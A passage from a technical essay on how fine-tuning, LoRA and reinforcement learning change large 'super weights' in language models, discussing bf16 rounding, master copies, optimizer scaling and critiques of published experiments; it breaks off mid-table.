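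Rounding can make a large weight appear unchanged in two ways. The training program may round away every update, so the weight actually stays fixed. Or the optimizer may change the weight in a 32-bit copy, but rounding to the 16-bit file that users download hides the change.

Two different bf16 values always differ by at least about 0.4%, so comparing bf16 files can't show a relative change of 0.1%. A change that small will appear as either zero or at least about 0.4%. If the law firm's super weights moved by 0.1%, it would need 32-bit checkpoints to measure the change.

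The same caution applies to activations. Chen and colleagues' survey reported the same peak activation for Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after instruction tuning, 7,968. Near that value, bf16 numbers are 32 apart. If the measurement was in bf16, as the published figures suggest, the true peaks could differ by up to 0.4% and still produce the same reading.

A fixed tolerance creates a different problem by hiding changes in small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) criticises an earlier study for treating any change below 0.00001 as no change. That rule counts a weight as unchanged when it doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, although the two values are about 134 bf16 spacings apart. The error affects only weights below about 0.002, because the smallest change bf16 can represent in a larger weight exceeds the tolerance. The rule would detect a change in a large super weight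 but miss some changes in the ordinary weights around it, which would distort a comparison between them. Zhu and colleagues instead use a relative tolerance of 0.001, which for two bf16 values gives the same result as testing whether they are exactly equal.

Rounding also makes the row a weaker comparison group. Most weights in a row are small, and a small weight can change in bf16 after an update that would be rounded away on a large weight. A fairer test compares the super weight with other weights of similar magnitude. If they move just as little, the number format is enough to explain why the super weight did not move.

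### What a master copy changes

Standard mixed-precision training avoids most of this loss by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights. The model computes with 16-bit weights, but the optimizer adds each update to the master copy, where small updates accumulate. It then rounds the result to produce new 16-bit weights for the next step.

The table shows how many updates of 0.00001 in the same direction it would take to change a weight's 16-bit value. The largest weight in the table, 0.83, is the highest magnitude that Subramanian and colleagues report for OLMo-1B.

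| Weight | Spacing of bf16 values | Smallest single step that registers | Steps needed with a master copy | Steps needed without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | 0.000015 | 0.0000076 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.206 | 0.00098 | 0.00049 | 49 | never changes |
| 0.83 | 0.0039 | 0.00195 | 196 | never changes |

In practice the counts would be higher, because most of Adam's steps are smaller than the learning rate and some cancel out.

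Training without the master copy can leave most weights unchanged. In an early set of experiments, Altaf stored the trainable weights directly in bf16 and later found that 77 to 98% of them had never changed. After Altaf switched to 32-bit storage, at most 0.001% were unchanged. Both figures are for full fine-tuning. An unchanged super weight in the bf16 runs could be explained by the storage format, so it would not show how training treats important weights.

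The mistake is common in at least one field. Singh examined 12 open codebases for fine-tuning vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Nine had a default or documented recipe that kept trainable weights in bf16 with no master copy. Four of these recipes train full weight matrices. The other five train LoRA adapters, and two of those also train the module that outputs the robot's actions. All five use learning rates high enough that full-sized updates to the adapters survive rounding.

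Singh then trained a model called SmolVLA both ways and checked every hundredth step. With all trainable weights in bf16 and the default learning rate of 0.0001, rounding erased 79 to 99% of the updates. With a 32-bit copy, at most 0.2% of the weights stayed unchanged in a step. The copy also raised the robot's success rate in simulation from 59.3%, with the codebase's standard storage, to 69.5%. At a learning rate ten times lower, the copy raised it from 4.3% to 49.3%, though both models were undertrained. The gain at the default rate shrank to about four percentage points when the robot revised its plan more often. These are robot models, but the rounding works the same way in a text model.

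A user can check the set-up in PyTorch before training by listing the number formats of the trainable weights:

```python
{p.dtype for p in model.parameters() if p.requires_grad}
```

If the weights are stored in `torch.bfloat16` and the optimizer keeps no 32-bit copy of them, small updates to large weights will be lost to rounding. PyTorch's AdamW does not keep such a copy.

When training keeps a master copy of the weights, it matters which copy the user compares. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, studied reinforcement learning in which the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy while a separate program generates answers with a bf16 copy. They found that the saved master copy could score 12 to 50 points below the bf16 copy made from it, even though each weight differs between the two by no more than half the gap between adjacent bf16 values,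 or at most 0.4%.

In another test, a single optimizer step with a learning rate of 0.000001 raised the 32-bit model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%. The bf16 version was still at 19% after three steps. The test was small, but together with the gap between the copies, it is strong evidence that tiny changes to very many weights can have a large combined effect. Because the other weights move too, a super weight that moves by a fraction of a percent is not necessarily the most likely cause of a capability loss, even if it is by far the most influential weight in the model.

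### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The number of weights that stay unchanged depends heavily on the kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the model generate its own answers, checks them automatically (for instance, against a known solution), and makes the successful ones more likely. Zhu and colleagues compared released checkpoints from before and after each kind of training and counted the weights whose bf16 values were identical.

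| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (two runs) | 79.7% and 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised, mathematics | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mixed subjects (two runs) | 36.3% and 38.4% |
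| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 91.7% |

Across all the checkpoints studied, supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% unchanged. The two Qwen3-14B models are the most useful pair to compare because they started from the same weights and reached similar performance in mathematics.

Altaf's measurements of other releases fit this pattern. In the OLMo 2 1B model, preference training (which teaches a model to favour one of two answers) left 39% of the entries unchanged, and the reinforcement learning that followed left 52% unchanged. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the base and instruction-tuned versions shared 14% of their entries.

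Two papers from 2026 attribute much of the lack of change in the weights to rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with reinforcement learning and compared the bf16 weights before and after every optimizer step. About 99% of the weights did not change in a given step, although about 99% of the gradients were non-zero. Using only the sizes of the weights and a learning rate of 0.000003, they calculated that rounding should hide 95 to 98% of single-step updates. Gao and Gao similarly found that only 0.4 to 0.5% of the bf16 weights in Qwen3-1.7B changed per step at a learning rate of 0.000001.

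These percentages describe single steps, so they don't conflict with the lower ones for whole runs. A claim that training changes 1% of the weights is therefore unclear without a time span. With a master copy, a weight can stay the same for 100 steps and change on the next. Even without one, a single large enough update during the run can leave a weight different at the end. Singh found 40 published SmolVLA models that had started from the same base, used the default learning rate and stored their weights in bf16. In the median model, only 22% of the sampled weights were identical to the base, even though a very high share of updates are lost to rounding at each step.

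Rounding also helps explain the gap between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning typically uses smaller learning rates, because larger ones make it unstable. Miahi and Belilovsky's runs became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate so that more updates would be large enough to survive rounding to bf16, most of the apparent lack of change disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and others (2025), who found the same when the weights were stored in 32-bit. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning changes most of a model's weights, but by amounts too small to show in a bf16 file.

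### Does reinforcement learning avoid important weights?

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the weights appear to move less than they do, but they argue that it doesn't explain which weights change. They argue that reinforcement learning steers updates away from principal weights. To find these, they break a matrix into its singular components, simple patterns ranked by strength, and rebuild it from the strongest few. The principal weights are the positions with the largest values in the rebuilt matrix. They use these weights as a stand-in for those with high curvature, which would take too much computation to measure directly in models that write long chains of reasoning.

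Their main test measures what share of the weights that changed during reinforcement learning are principal. If the changes were located at random, this share would match the share of principal weights in the whole matrix. It was consistently lower across layers. The changed weights were also small in magnitude more often than expected by chance.

The second result suggests a simpler explanation for the first. Principal weights tend to be large, and bf16 shows a change in a large weight only after a larger step. Even if an optimizer moved every weight by the same amount, principal weights would be underrepresented among the visible changes. Zhu and colleagues reply that the optimizer accumulates its updates in 32-bit, so rounding cannot be the whole cause. But the accumulated total can still be too small to change the bf16 value by the end of the run. One of their training set-ups used 320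 steps of four updates each, with a learning rate of 0.000001. Even if every update had been a full-sized step in the same direction, the total would have been about 0.0013. A weight of 0.83 has to move by 0.00195 before its bf16 value changes.

Independent runs from the same base model tend to change the same positions. In one down-projection, for example, 58.5% of the positions changed in either of two runs were changed in both, against 45.3% expected by chance. The researchers also tried to disturb this pattern by rotating the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in a way that left the model's outputs the same. Agreement with an unrotated run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. They take this as strong causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained model steers the updates. But rotation also changes the magnitude of the weight at each position, and therefore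 the step needed to register a change, so the same drop would be expected from rounding alone.

Their evidence on the structure of whole matrices is harder to attribute to rounding. Supervised fine-tuning substantially rotated the strongest singular directions, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. This held for the two Qwen3-14B models with similar mathematics scores, so the difference isn't simply that one model learned more. The result supports the view that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's main structure less, but it doesn't show that the optimizer avoids particular weights, since an update that is small everywhere would also leave the strongest directions in place.

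Zhu and colleagues also say that supervised fine-tuning targets principal weights. Counting changed positions can't establish this for a run like the one on Qwen3-8B-Base, which changed 99.4% of the weights. When nearly every weight has changed, principal weights make up almost the same share of the changed weights as of all weights, regardless of which ones changed most. The rotation of the strongest directions is better evidence, but it describes whole matrices, not individual weights.

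None of these tests measures super weights individually. The principal set is very broad, covering half of each matrix in one experiment, while most models with super weights have at most three. A super weight might belong to the principal set and still move more than most of its members. Repeating the overlap test on 32-bit master copies would remove the effect of rounding. Checking the published super-weight positions in those copies would show whether reinforcement learning moves super weights less than other weights of the same size.

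## What LoRA changes and what it leaves alone

LoRA trains an adapter, a pair of small matrices B and A, for each matrix it modifies. An adapter on the down-projection can change any weight in that matrix, including the super weight. If the down-projection has no adapter, the super weight cannot change, so there is no need to compare checkpoints.

### Where the adapters sit

The first LoRA experiments adapted only two attention matrices in each layer, but *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) describes adapting every attention and MLP matrix as the standard practice since then. This practice also adapts the down-projections, including their super weights.

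Leaving the MLP matrices out can make the model learn less. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on programming problems with adapters on the attention matrices, the MLP matrices or both. The attention-only models scored lowest at every rank they tried, and most of the benefit of adapting both came from the MLP matrices. Subramanian and colleagues got a similar result with OLMo-1B, where adapters on the down-projections alone reached 68.77% on ARC-Easy, compared with 66.88% for adapters on the attention matrices, despite having fewer trainable parameters (1.31 million against 2.1 million). Each figure comes from a single run. Neither team compared retention across placements, so these results don't show whether avoiding the down-projections helps a model keep its existing capabilities.

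As in the law firm's first run, attention-only adapters can still change the super activation by altering the super weight's input. Adapters on the gate and up projections affect that input more directly because they can change the two rows that compute it.

The choice of layers may matter as much as the choice of matrices. In *L2-LoRA*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on mathematics with an adapter in only one layer at a time. Training a lower layer improved performance on mathematics very little and reduced accuracy on general questions more than training a higher layer, although the effects were only around one or two percentage points. Since most known super weights are in early layers, keeping adapters out of those layers would also protect those weights. But each run adapted a whole layer, so the extra loss could come from any of the layer's millions of other weights.

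### How far an adapter can move one weight

Suppose that an adapter does cover the down-projection. The change at row i and column j is

ΔW(i, j) = (α/r) · Σ B(i, k) · A(k, j), summed over k = 1 to r

The sum is the dot product of row i of B and column j of A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|ΔW(i, j)| ≤ (α/r) · ‖row i of B‖ · ‖column j of A‖

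The original weight W(i, j) does not appear on the right-hand side. If the rows of B and the columns of A have similar lengths throughout the matrix, the limit on absolute change is similar for large and small weights. The limit on relative change, |ΔW(i, j)| / |W(i, j)|, is therefore lower for larger weights.

For example, Subramanian and colleagues give 0.206 as the average magnitude of the weights they call super weights in OLMo-1B, about 58 times that of their neighbours, so the neighbours average about 0.0035. A change of 0.0003 is 0.15% of 0.206 but about 8.6% of 0.0035. If the user then merges the adapter into a bf16 file, rounding removes the change to the larger weight. If the input to a super weight stays the same, changing the weight by 0.15% changes the product of the two by 0.15%. The largest activations in the LLaMA2 models normally vary much more than that from text to text.

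The assumption of similar lengths may fail at exactly the positions that matter here. The gradient for column j of A is proportional to the values in input channel j, and a super weight's input channel carries an exceptionally large value. Depending on the optimizer, that column of A may grow more than the others, which would raise the limit for the super weight. The actual change is easy to compute. For the super weight of Llama2-7B, with an adapter trained in Hugging Face's PEFT library:

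```python
layer = tuned.get_base_model().model.layers[1].mlp.down_proj
A = layer.lora_A["default"].weight.detach().float()
B = layer.lora_B["default"].weight.detach().float()
change = layer.scaling["default"] * (B[2533] @ A[:, 7890])
```

If the layer has no `lora_A`, no adapter covers it and the change is zero.

The same large input multiplies every weight in the super weight's column, so the other weights in that column need the same check. OLMo-1B has 2,047 of these other weights, and each writes into a different channel of the residual stream. If training changed every weight in the column by 0.0003, the combined change in the other channels, measured as the length of a vector, would be √2,047 ≈ 45 times the change in the super weight's own channel. Freezing only the super weight would prevent very little of this disturbance. The bound doesn't determine whether the disturbance harms the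 model.

### An error in the typical-case formula

The bound describes the worst case, and the dot product of two unrelated vectors is usually much smaller than the product of their lengths. Subramanian and colleagues therefore also estimate a typical change. They treat the entries of B and A as independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations σ_B and σ_A. Their Proposition 4 gives the average absolute change as

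α · σ_B · σ_A · √(2/π)

This contradicts their own proof. Each product B(i, k) · A(k, j) has a standard deviation of σ_B · σ_A. Because the r products are independent and their signs vary, they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of √r · σ_B · σ_A rather than r · σ_B · σ_A. The average absolute value of the sum is approximately √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Multiplying by α/r gives

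α · σ_B · σ_A · √(2/(πr))

which is smaller than the published formula by a factor of √r, or about 2.8 at rank 8. The variance stated in the same proposition confirms the mistake. At rank 8 it implies a standard deviation of about 0.35 · α · σ_B · σ_A, whereas the published average is about 0.80 · α · σ_B · σ_A. The average absolute value of a quantity with mean zero can never exceed its standard deviation.

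Neither the published formula nor the corrected one contains the original weight, so the conclusion that larger weights change proportionally less still holds. The correction does affect how the size of the change depends on rank. Many users set α to twice the rank, as Biderman and colleagues recommend. With that setting, going from rank 16 to rank 256 would make the typical change 4 times larger if σ_B and σ_A stayed the same, whereas the published formula implies 16 times.

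### Two freezing experiments

Subramanian and colleagues ran two experiments that froze parts of LoRA adapters, and concluded that super weights need no special treatment with LoRA. However, both experiments put adapters only on attention matrices, so the super weights kept their original values in every run, whether or not parts of the adapters were frozen.

One experiment restricted how much LoRA could change attention entries that share indices with large down-projection weights. The researchers found the rows and columns of the 10,000 largest weights in the model, then multiplied the adapter's update at the same row and column numbers in the attention matrices by a factor between 0 (a complete freeze) and 1 (ordinary LoRA). The complete freeze covered 6.8% of the adapter's trainable parameters in OLMo-1B and 0.5% in OLMo-7B. In single runs with six different factors, ARC-Easy accuracy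 stayed between 66.46% and 66.88% for the smaller model and between 76.4% and 78.0% for the larger one. The researchers then repeated the runs at factors 0 and 1 with ten random seeds.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary LoRA adapter, computed its change to the weights, BA · α/r, and found the 1,000 positions where that change was largest. They then trained again with the matching rows of B and columns of A frozen. The paper is inconsistent about whether this second training continued from the finished adapter or started afresh. This matters because B starts at zero, so freezing a row of B in a fresh run prevents any change to that row of the weight matrix. In a continued run, the frozen row of B keeps its values from the first training.

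| What was frozen | Model | Seeds | Ordinary LoRA | LoRA with freeze | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries sharing indices with large weights | OLMo-1B | 10 | 62.90% ± 0.45 | 62.90% ± 0.45 | 60.65% |
| | OLMo-7B | 10 | 66.05% ± 1.14 | 66.05% ± 1.14 | 73.3% |
| Adapter's 1,000 largest changes | OLMo-1B | 3 | 62.72% ± 0.62 | 62.77% ± 0.62 | 60.65% |
| | OLMo-7B | 3 | 65.07% ± 1.46 | 64.09% ± 3.38 | 73.3% |

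The justification for matching indices concerns the super weight's output, while the experiment is meant to test its input. Row r of the attention output matrix and a super weight in row r both write into channel r of the residual stream. But the model computes the super weight's input from all 2,048 channels of the hidden state, and channel r has no special role in it. The columns correspond even less well, because a down-projection in OLMo-1B has 8,192 columns and an attention matrix has 2,048. The super weight in column 8041 therefore has no matching attention column.

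Both experiments measure how well the model learns ARC-Easy, the task it was trained on. They are reasonable evidence that LoRA can learn a task about equally well with a small part of the adapter frozen. The researchers did not test whether either version had lost other abilities, so the results are not evidence about retention.

The researchers also don't explain two odd results. With ten seeds, ordinary LoRA averaged 62.90% on OLMo-1B, but the single run reported elsewhere in the paper reached 66.88%, almost nine standard deviations higher, so the runs must have differed in something other than the seed. On OLMo-7B, the ten-seed average of 66.05% is more than seven points below the model's score before fine-tuning, which means training made the model worse at the task it was trained on.

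In eight of the ten OLMo-1B pairs and all ten OLMo-7B pairs, the two arms produced identical predictions on a test of 2,376 questions. Freezing 6.8% of the trainable parameters would normally change at least a few borderline answers, so the freeze may not have been active in most of these runs. Comparing the saved adapters would show whether it was.

A separate measurement in the same paper gives an average change of 0.15% for super weights under LoRA, but their true change was zero. According to a table caption, the researchers took the 0.15% from the attention matrices, at the same row and column numbers as the super weights. They cite it as confirmation that larger weights change proportionally less, but a single average can't confirm that without a comparison to smaller weights.

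A direct test would put adapters on the down-projections, freeze the super weights, and compare how well the model retains its capabilities with an ordinary run and a control that freezes randomly chosen weights. The freeze would have to apply to individual entries of the product BA. Freezing a row of B would freeze all 8,192 weights in that row of the down-projection, so any effect might come from weights other than the super weights.

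### Does LoRA lose fewer capabilities than full fine-tuning?

The main early evidence that it does comes from Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama2-7B on programming and mathematics. For each subject, they used both question-and-answer pairs and up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. They measured retention as average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. Their adapters covered every attention and MLP matrix.

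Comparing the methods after equal amounts of training is misleading, because LoRA often learns less, which can itself reduce forgetting. After 20 billion tokens of code, for instance, rank-256 LoRA retained 61.7% against 54.5% for full fine-tuning, but it also solved fewer programming problems (22.4% against 26.3%). The more informative comparisons are between models that match on either learning or retention:

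| Training data | Method | Score on the trained subject | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions | LoRA, rank 256, 4 epochs | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| | Full fine-tuning, 8 epochs | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Mathematics questions | LoRA, rank 256, 4 epochs | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| | Full fine-tuning, 2 epochs | 64.1% | 59.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | LoRA, rank 256, 20 billion tokens | 20.2% | 61.6% |
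| | Full fine-tuning, 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 61.8% |

For programming questions, LoRA matched the best score of full fine-tuning and retained 18.5 points more. For mathematics, full fine-tuning learned more and retained about as much. For a broader mixture of instructions and conversations, full fine-tuning retained slightly more after two epochs but less than any LoRA model after six.

Biderman and colleagues applied LoRA adapters to the down-projection that contains Llama2-7B's super weight, so LoRA's advantage in programming cannot depend on leaving that weight untouched. The super weight may have changed less than in full fine-tuning, but they did not measure that.

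### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning reached about the same accuracy. The LoRA models still forgot less of the original training data, so LoRA's advantage isn't simply a result of learning less.

To find structural differences between the fine-tuned matrices, the researchers then broke each one into its singular components and compared its ten strongest directions with every singular direction of the original matrix. If a direction's cosine similarity with every original direction was below a chosen threshold, they called it an intruder dimension. LoRA produced many of these, while full fine-tuning produced almost none and mostly made small adjustments to existing directions. In Llama2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared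 in LoRA models up to at least rank 256 but were absent from a mathematics model at rank 2,048.

An intruder dimension is a pattern over the whole matrix, so it generally alters every weight a little. To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the researchers weakened the strongest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 Llama2-7B model trained on mathematics, reducing these dimensions to 30% of their strength removed about a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on text like the original training data. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 0.1%. The same reduction at rank 16 removed 46.5% of the forgetting, but accuracy fell by 15%.

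As a control, they weakened a neighbouring direction that came from the original model, and forgetting increased. This shows that weakening just any strong direction doesn't reduce forgetting. But the control damages what the model learned in its original training, whereas weakening an intruder undoes part of the fine-tuning. Shrinking the rest of the update by the same amount would be a better comparison, because any smaller update might cause less forgetting. The experiment is still good evidence that LoRA's forgetting can come from changes spread across whole matrices, which freezing a few super weights would not prevent.

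How much LoRA forgot also depended on how it was trained. When Shuttleworth and colleagues raised LoRA's learning rate, intruder dimensions and forgetting increased together, until LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning. Fixing α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank also increased forgetting but hardly changed accuracy on the new task. When they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next task, LoRA lost earlier abilities faster than full fine-tuning did.

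### Comparisons since 2025

In more recent work, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning consistently causes less forgetting. Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained two sizes of an image classifier on four tasks in sequence and measured how far accuracy on earlier tasks fell from its peak. *Least but not Last* (2026) compares LoRA variants with full fine-tuning and also finds less forgetting with LoRA in some comparisons and more in others. Higher scores mean more forgetting, and the scales differ between the papers, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

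| Source | Comparison | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad and colleagues | ViT-Base, 86 million weights | 0.0740 | 0.1491 |
| | ViT-Large, 303 million weights | 0.0685 | 0.0228 |
| *Least but not Last* | Accuracy on new task about 93% with both | 5.30 | 6.62 |
| | Accuracy on new task 87.6% (full) and 90.1% (LoRA) | 2.69 | 0.43 |

In the image experiments, LoRA forgot twice as much as full fine-tuning in the smaller model and a third as much in the larger one. The exact figures may not carry over to language models, partly because the forgotten skills came from earlier fine-tuning rather than the original training. As in the RoBERTa experiment, low ranks forgot more than high ranks when tasks followed one another. Biderman and colleagues found the opposite for a single task, where higher ranks usually learned more and forgot more. A low rank is therefore safer for a single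 fine-tuning run than for a long series of them.

The part of a matrix that an adapter starts from can matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. PiSSA, a variant that trains the strongest singular components of the original matrix, had the highest forgetting of any method in both image models, at 0.2089 and 0.2339. MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest components, scored 2.11 in the first comparison from *Least but not Last*, well below both ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning, with slightly higher accuracy on the new task. These results favour leaving a matrix's strongest components alone, but they concern whole directions, each involving many weights, rather than individual weights.

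Other recent papers don't compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, but they show that ordinary LoRA can substantially reduce a model's earlier abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* reports a substantial drop in performance outside the new task. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-7B on common-sense questions with LoRA, and its average on MMLU, a four-option test of academic subjects, fell from 29.8% to 23.1%. With a penalty on the adapters, strongest in the lower layers, the average fell only to 28.3%. Guessing scores 25%, so the original model had little measurable knowledge to lose, and the drop is weak evidence of how much a stronger model would forget.

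None of these comparisons measured how much a super weight changed. Biderman and colleagues have published their adapters and fully fine-tuned checkpoints for Llama2-7B, so researchers could calculate the change in the super weight at row 2533 and column 7890 for each model and compare it with how much the model forgot. If the weight barely changed in the models that forgot most, that change probably did not cause their losses. If it changed most in those models, repeating the training with the weight frozen would be worthwhile.

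## How gradient and curvature scaling affect the updates

Subramanian and colleagues argue that the optimizer already leaves super weights almost unchanged, which would make freezing them pointless. They reason that a super weight's large input gives the loss sharp curvature with respect to that weight, and that sharp curvature makes the updates small. The claim about large inputs is correct for a single simplified layer. Whether sharp curvature makes the updates small depends on the optimizer, and with Adam it does not.

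### The argument for one linear layer

Suppose that a layer computes y = Wx for a single input x. The weight in row r and column j affects the loss only by adding W(r, j) · x(j) to output r. The slope and the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight are therefore

gradient = δ(r) · x(j)

curvature = h(r) · x(j)²

where δ(r) and h(r) are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to output r. All the weights in a row share the same δ(r) and h(r), so their gradients and curvatures differ only because their inputs differ.

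The amplification ratio, M, is the size of a weight's input activation divided by the average activation size in that layer. A super weight has M times the gradient of a typical weight in its row and M² times the curvature. An optimizer that divides each gradient by the curvature therefore gives the super weight a step 1/M the size of a typical one. Because its input is M times larger, this step changes the output as much as a typical weight's step does. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that freezing a super weight removes no more from training than freezing an ordinary weight, which would make freezing it redundant.

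Neither formula includes the weight's own value, so the argument's conclusions about a super weight also apply to every other weight in its column, including weights close to zero.

To check that M is large in practice, the researchers ran 100 prompts through Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small 24-layer model. M averaged between 5 and 10 in most layers, but 40.6 in layer 2, 52.0 in layer 3 and 49.5 in layer 21, with peaks above 200. They take a larger figure, about 1,000, from *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which found down-projection inputs up to a thousand times the average in Llama2-7B. These outliers appeared in only a few layers, mostly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops.

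M is therefore about 1 at most tokens in a training batch, which weakens the effect. For example, in a text of 2,000 tokens, the super weight's input might be 1,000 times the typical size at the first token and typical everywhere else. If δ has the same size at every token and its sign varies at random, the super weight's total gradient is about 22 times that of its neighbours, and its curvature is about 500 times theirs. The curvature ratio is still the square of the gradient ratio, but the effective M is about 22 instead of 1,000.

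### The same gradient under different optimizers

The table compares a super weight with a typical weight in the same row, using M = 50, which is close to the averages in layers 3 and 21. The effect on the output is the step multiplied by the input.

| Update rule | Super weight's step, relative to a typical weight | Effect on the output, relative to a typical weight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | M = 50 | M² = 2,500 |
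| Adam | about 1 | about M = 50 |
| Gradient divided by curvature, weight by weight | 1/M = 0.02 | 1 |

Adam's entry is about 1 because dividing by the root of the average squared gradient cancels the factor of 50. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that Adam's updates are closer to equal at all positions. Their theorem therefore does not describe AdamW, a variant of Adam that they used in all their training experiments. The result may seem to carry over because Adam resembles a second-order method in some ways. *Beyond Adam* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2025), a comparison of optimizers for fine-tuning models of atoms and molecules, describes Adam's division as a coarse approximation to dividing by the curvature. However, squared gradients grow with M², so their root grows only with M, and dividing by it cancels the larger gradient without shrinking the step any further.

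Adam changes large weights proportionally less, as LoRA does, but because of their size, not their curvature. Their updates still affect the output more than a typical weight's update does. Suppose a row has 8,192 weights, one input is 50 times the size of the others, and every weight takes an equal step in the direction that reduces the same error. The super weight, which multiplies the large input, then contributes 0.6% of the change in the output. If its input is 1,000 times larger than the others, it contributes 10.9%. According to the theorem, its share would be 0.012% in both cases.

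### Does the loss prevent overshooting?

Subramanian and colleagues reply that curvature constrains Adam's updates indirectly. Changing a weight by Δw adds ½ · curvature · (Δw)² to the loss. For a step of a given size, this penalty is M² times larger at a super weight, and they expect it to limit the effective step over training.

The formula is right, but Adam computes each step from gradients it has already received, so a step can overshoot and raise the loss before later gradients correct it. A user would freeze the weight to avoid any damage from that step.

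After a weight overshoots, its gradient changes sign. If the sign keeps alternating, the running average of the gradients shrinks towards zero but the average of their squares does not, so Adam takes shorter steps. These shorter steps keep the weight near the value that minimises the fine-tuning loss, which may not be its original value. If the law firm trains only on contracts, its data may not pull a weight back towards the value the model needs for general questions.

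This effect may also never slow the super weight, because the other weights in the row reduce the same error. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) solves this case exactly for one input vector and a squared-error loss. It replaces Adam with a simpler rule, sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. If the weights in a row start at zero, they all end at the same magnitude, however much the input values they multiply differ. By the same reasoning, the weights in a pretrained row all change by the same total amount, so under these assumptions the super weight moves as far as its neighbours no matter how long training lasts.

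Subramanian and colleagues also cite a stability result by Furuya and others (2025), which requires a smaller step size where activations are larger. But that step size is a coefficient that scales what a layer adds to its input when the model runs. It is not a learning rate, so it does not limit how far training moves a weight.

### What happens when weights share an error

Even for second-order methods, the 1/M result depends on treating each weight separately. The following calculation uses the same layer and single input as Subramanian and colleagues' paper, but does not appear there.

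The full curvature matrix for a row also records how changes in pairs of weights interact. It is

H = h · x · xᵀ

with entries h · x(i) · x(j). The squared terms from the earlier formula lie on its diagonal. Newton's method, the standard second-order method, looks for a change Δw that satisfies HΔw = −δx. Many changes do, because any of them will work if it moves the output by −δ/h. The smallest is

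Δw = −(δ/h) · x / ‖x‖²

which is proportional to x. The super weight therefore moves M times as far as a typical weight, the opposite of what the diagonal calculation gives. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of H, as practical second-order methods often do, leaves the direction unchanged.

A row with two weights shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the inputs are 50 and 1 and the output needs to rise by 1. The smallest Newton step raises the first weight by 0.01999 and the second by 0.0004, which raises the output by 1. The diagonal rule raises the first weight by 0.02 and the second by 1, which raises the output by 2. The first weight, which is the super weight, moves almost the same amount in both cases. It looks suppressed under the diagonal rule only because the other weight moves so far. The diagonal rule sizes each weight's step to correct the whole error alone, so in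 a row of 8,192 weights the combined correction would be 8,192 times too large unless the user lowered the learning rate to match.

*Neural Weight Compression for Language Models* (2025) contains an argument for ignoring the interactions, namely that a strong outlier makes the curvature matrix effectively diagonally dominant. For a single input this is not so. With inputs of 50 and 1, the matrix is

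```
h ·  | 2500   50 |
     |   50    1 |
```

and in the second row the off-diagonal entry is 50 times the diagonal one. The diagonal can still be good enough for that paper's purpose, which is to estimate how sensitive each weight is to compression.

The diagonal result holds again when the average covers many inputs whose channels are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero. The products x(i) · x(j) for different channels then cancel out, leaving only the squared terms. This is unlikely at a super weight. When a text opens with the beginning-of-sequence token, that token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same in every such text, and averaging over more texts cannot cancel the products. Inputs do vary at ordinary tokens, so the diagonal result may be a better approximation there.

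### Sophia, K-FAC, Shampoo and Muon

Several newer or less common optimizers use more information than Adam. The table gives each optimizer's step on a super weight relative to its step on a typical weight. These results are derived from the update rules in the same way, using idealised versions without momentum. The last column assumes many varied inputs with uncorrelated channels.

| Optimizer | How it scales the gradient | One input | Many inputs |
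|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Divides by the root of the average squared gradient, weight by weight | 1 | 1 |
| Sophia | Divides by an estimate of the curvature, weight by weight, and caps the step | 1/M, or nearer 1 where the cap applies | 1/M, or nearer 1 where the cap applies |
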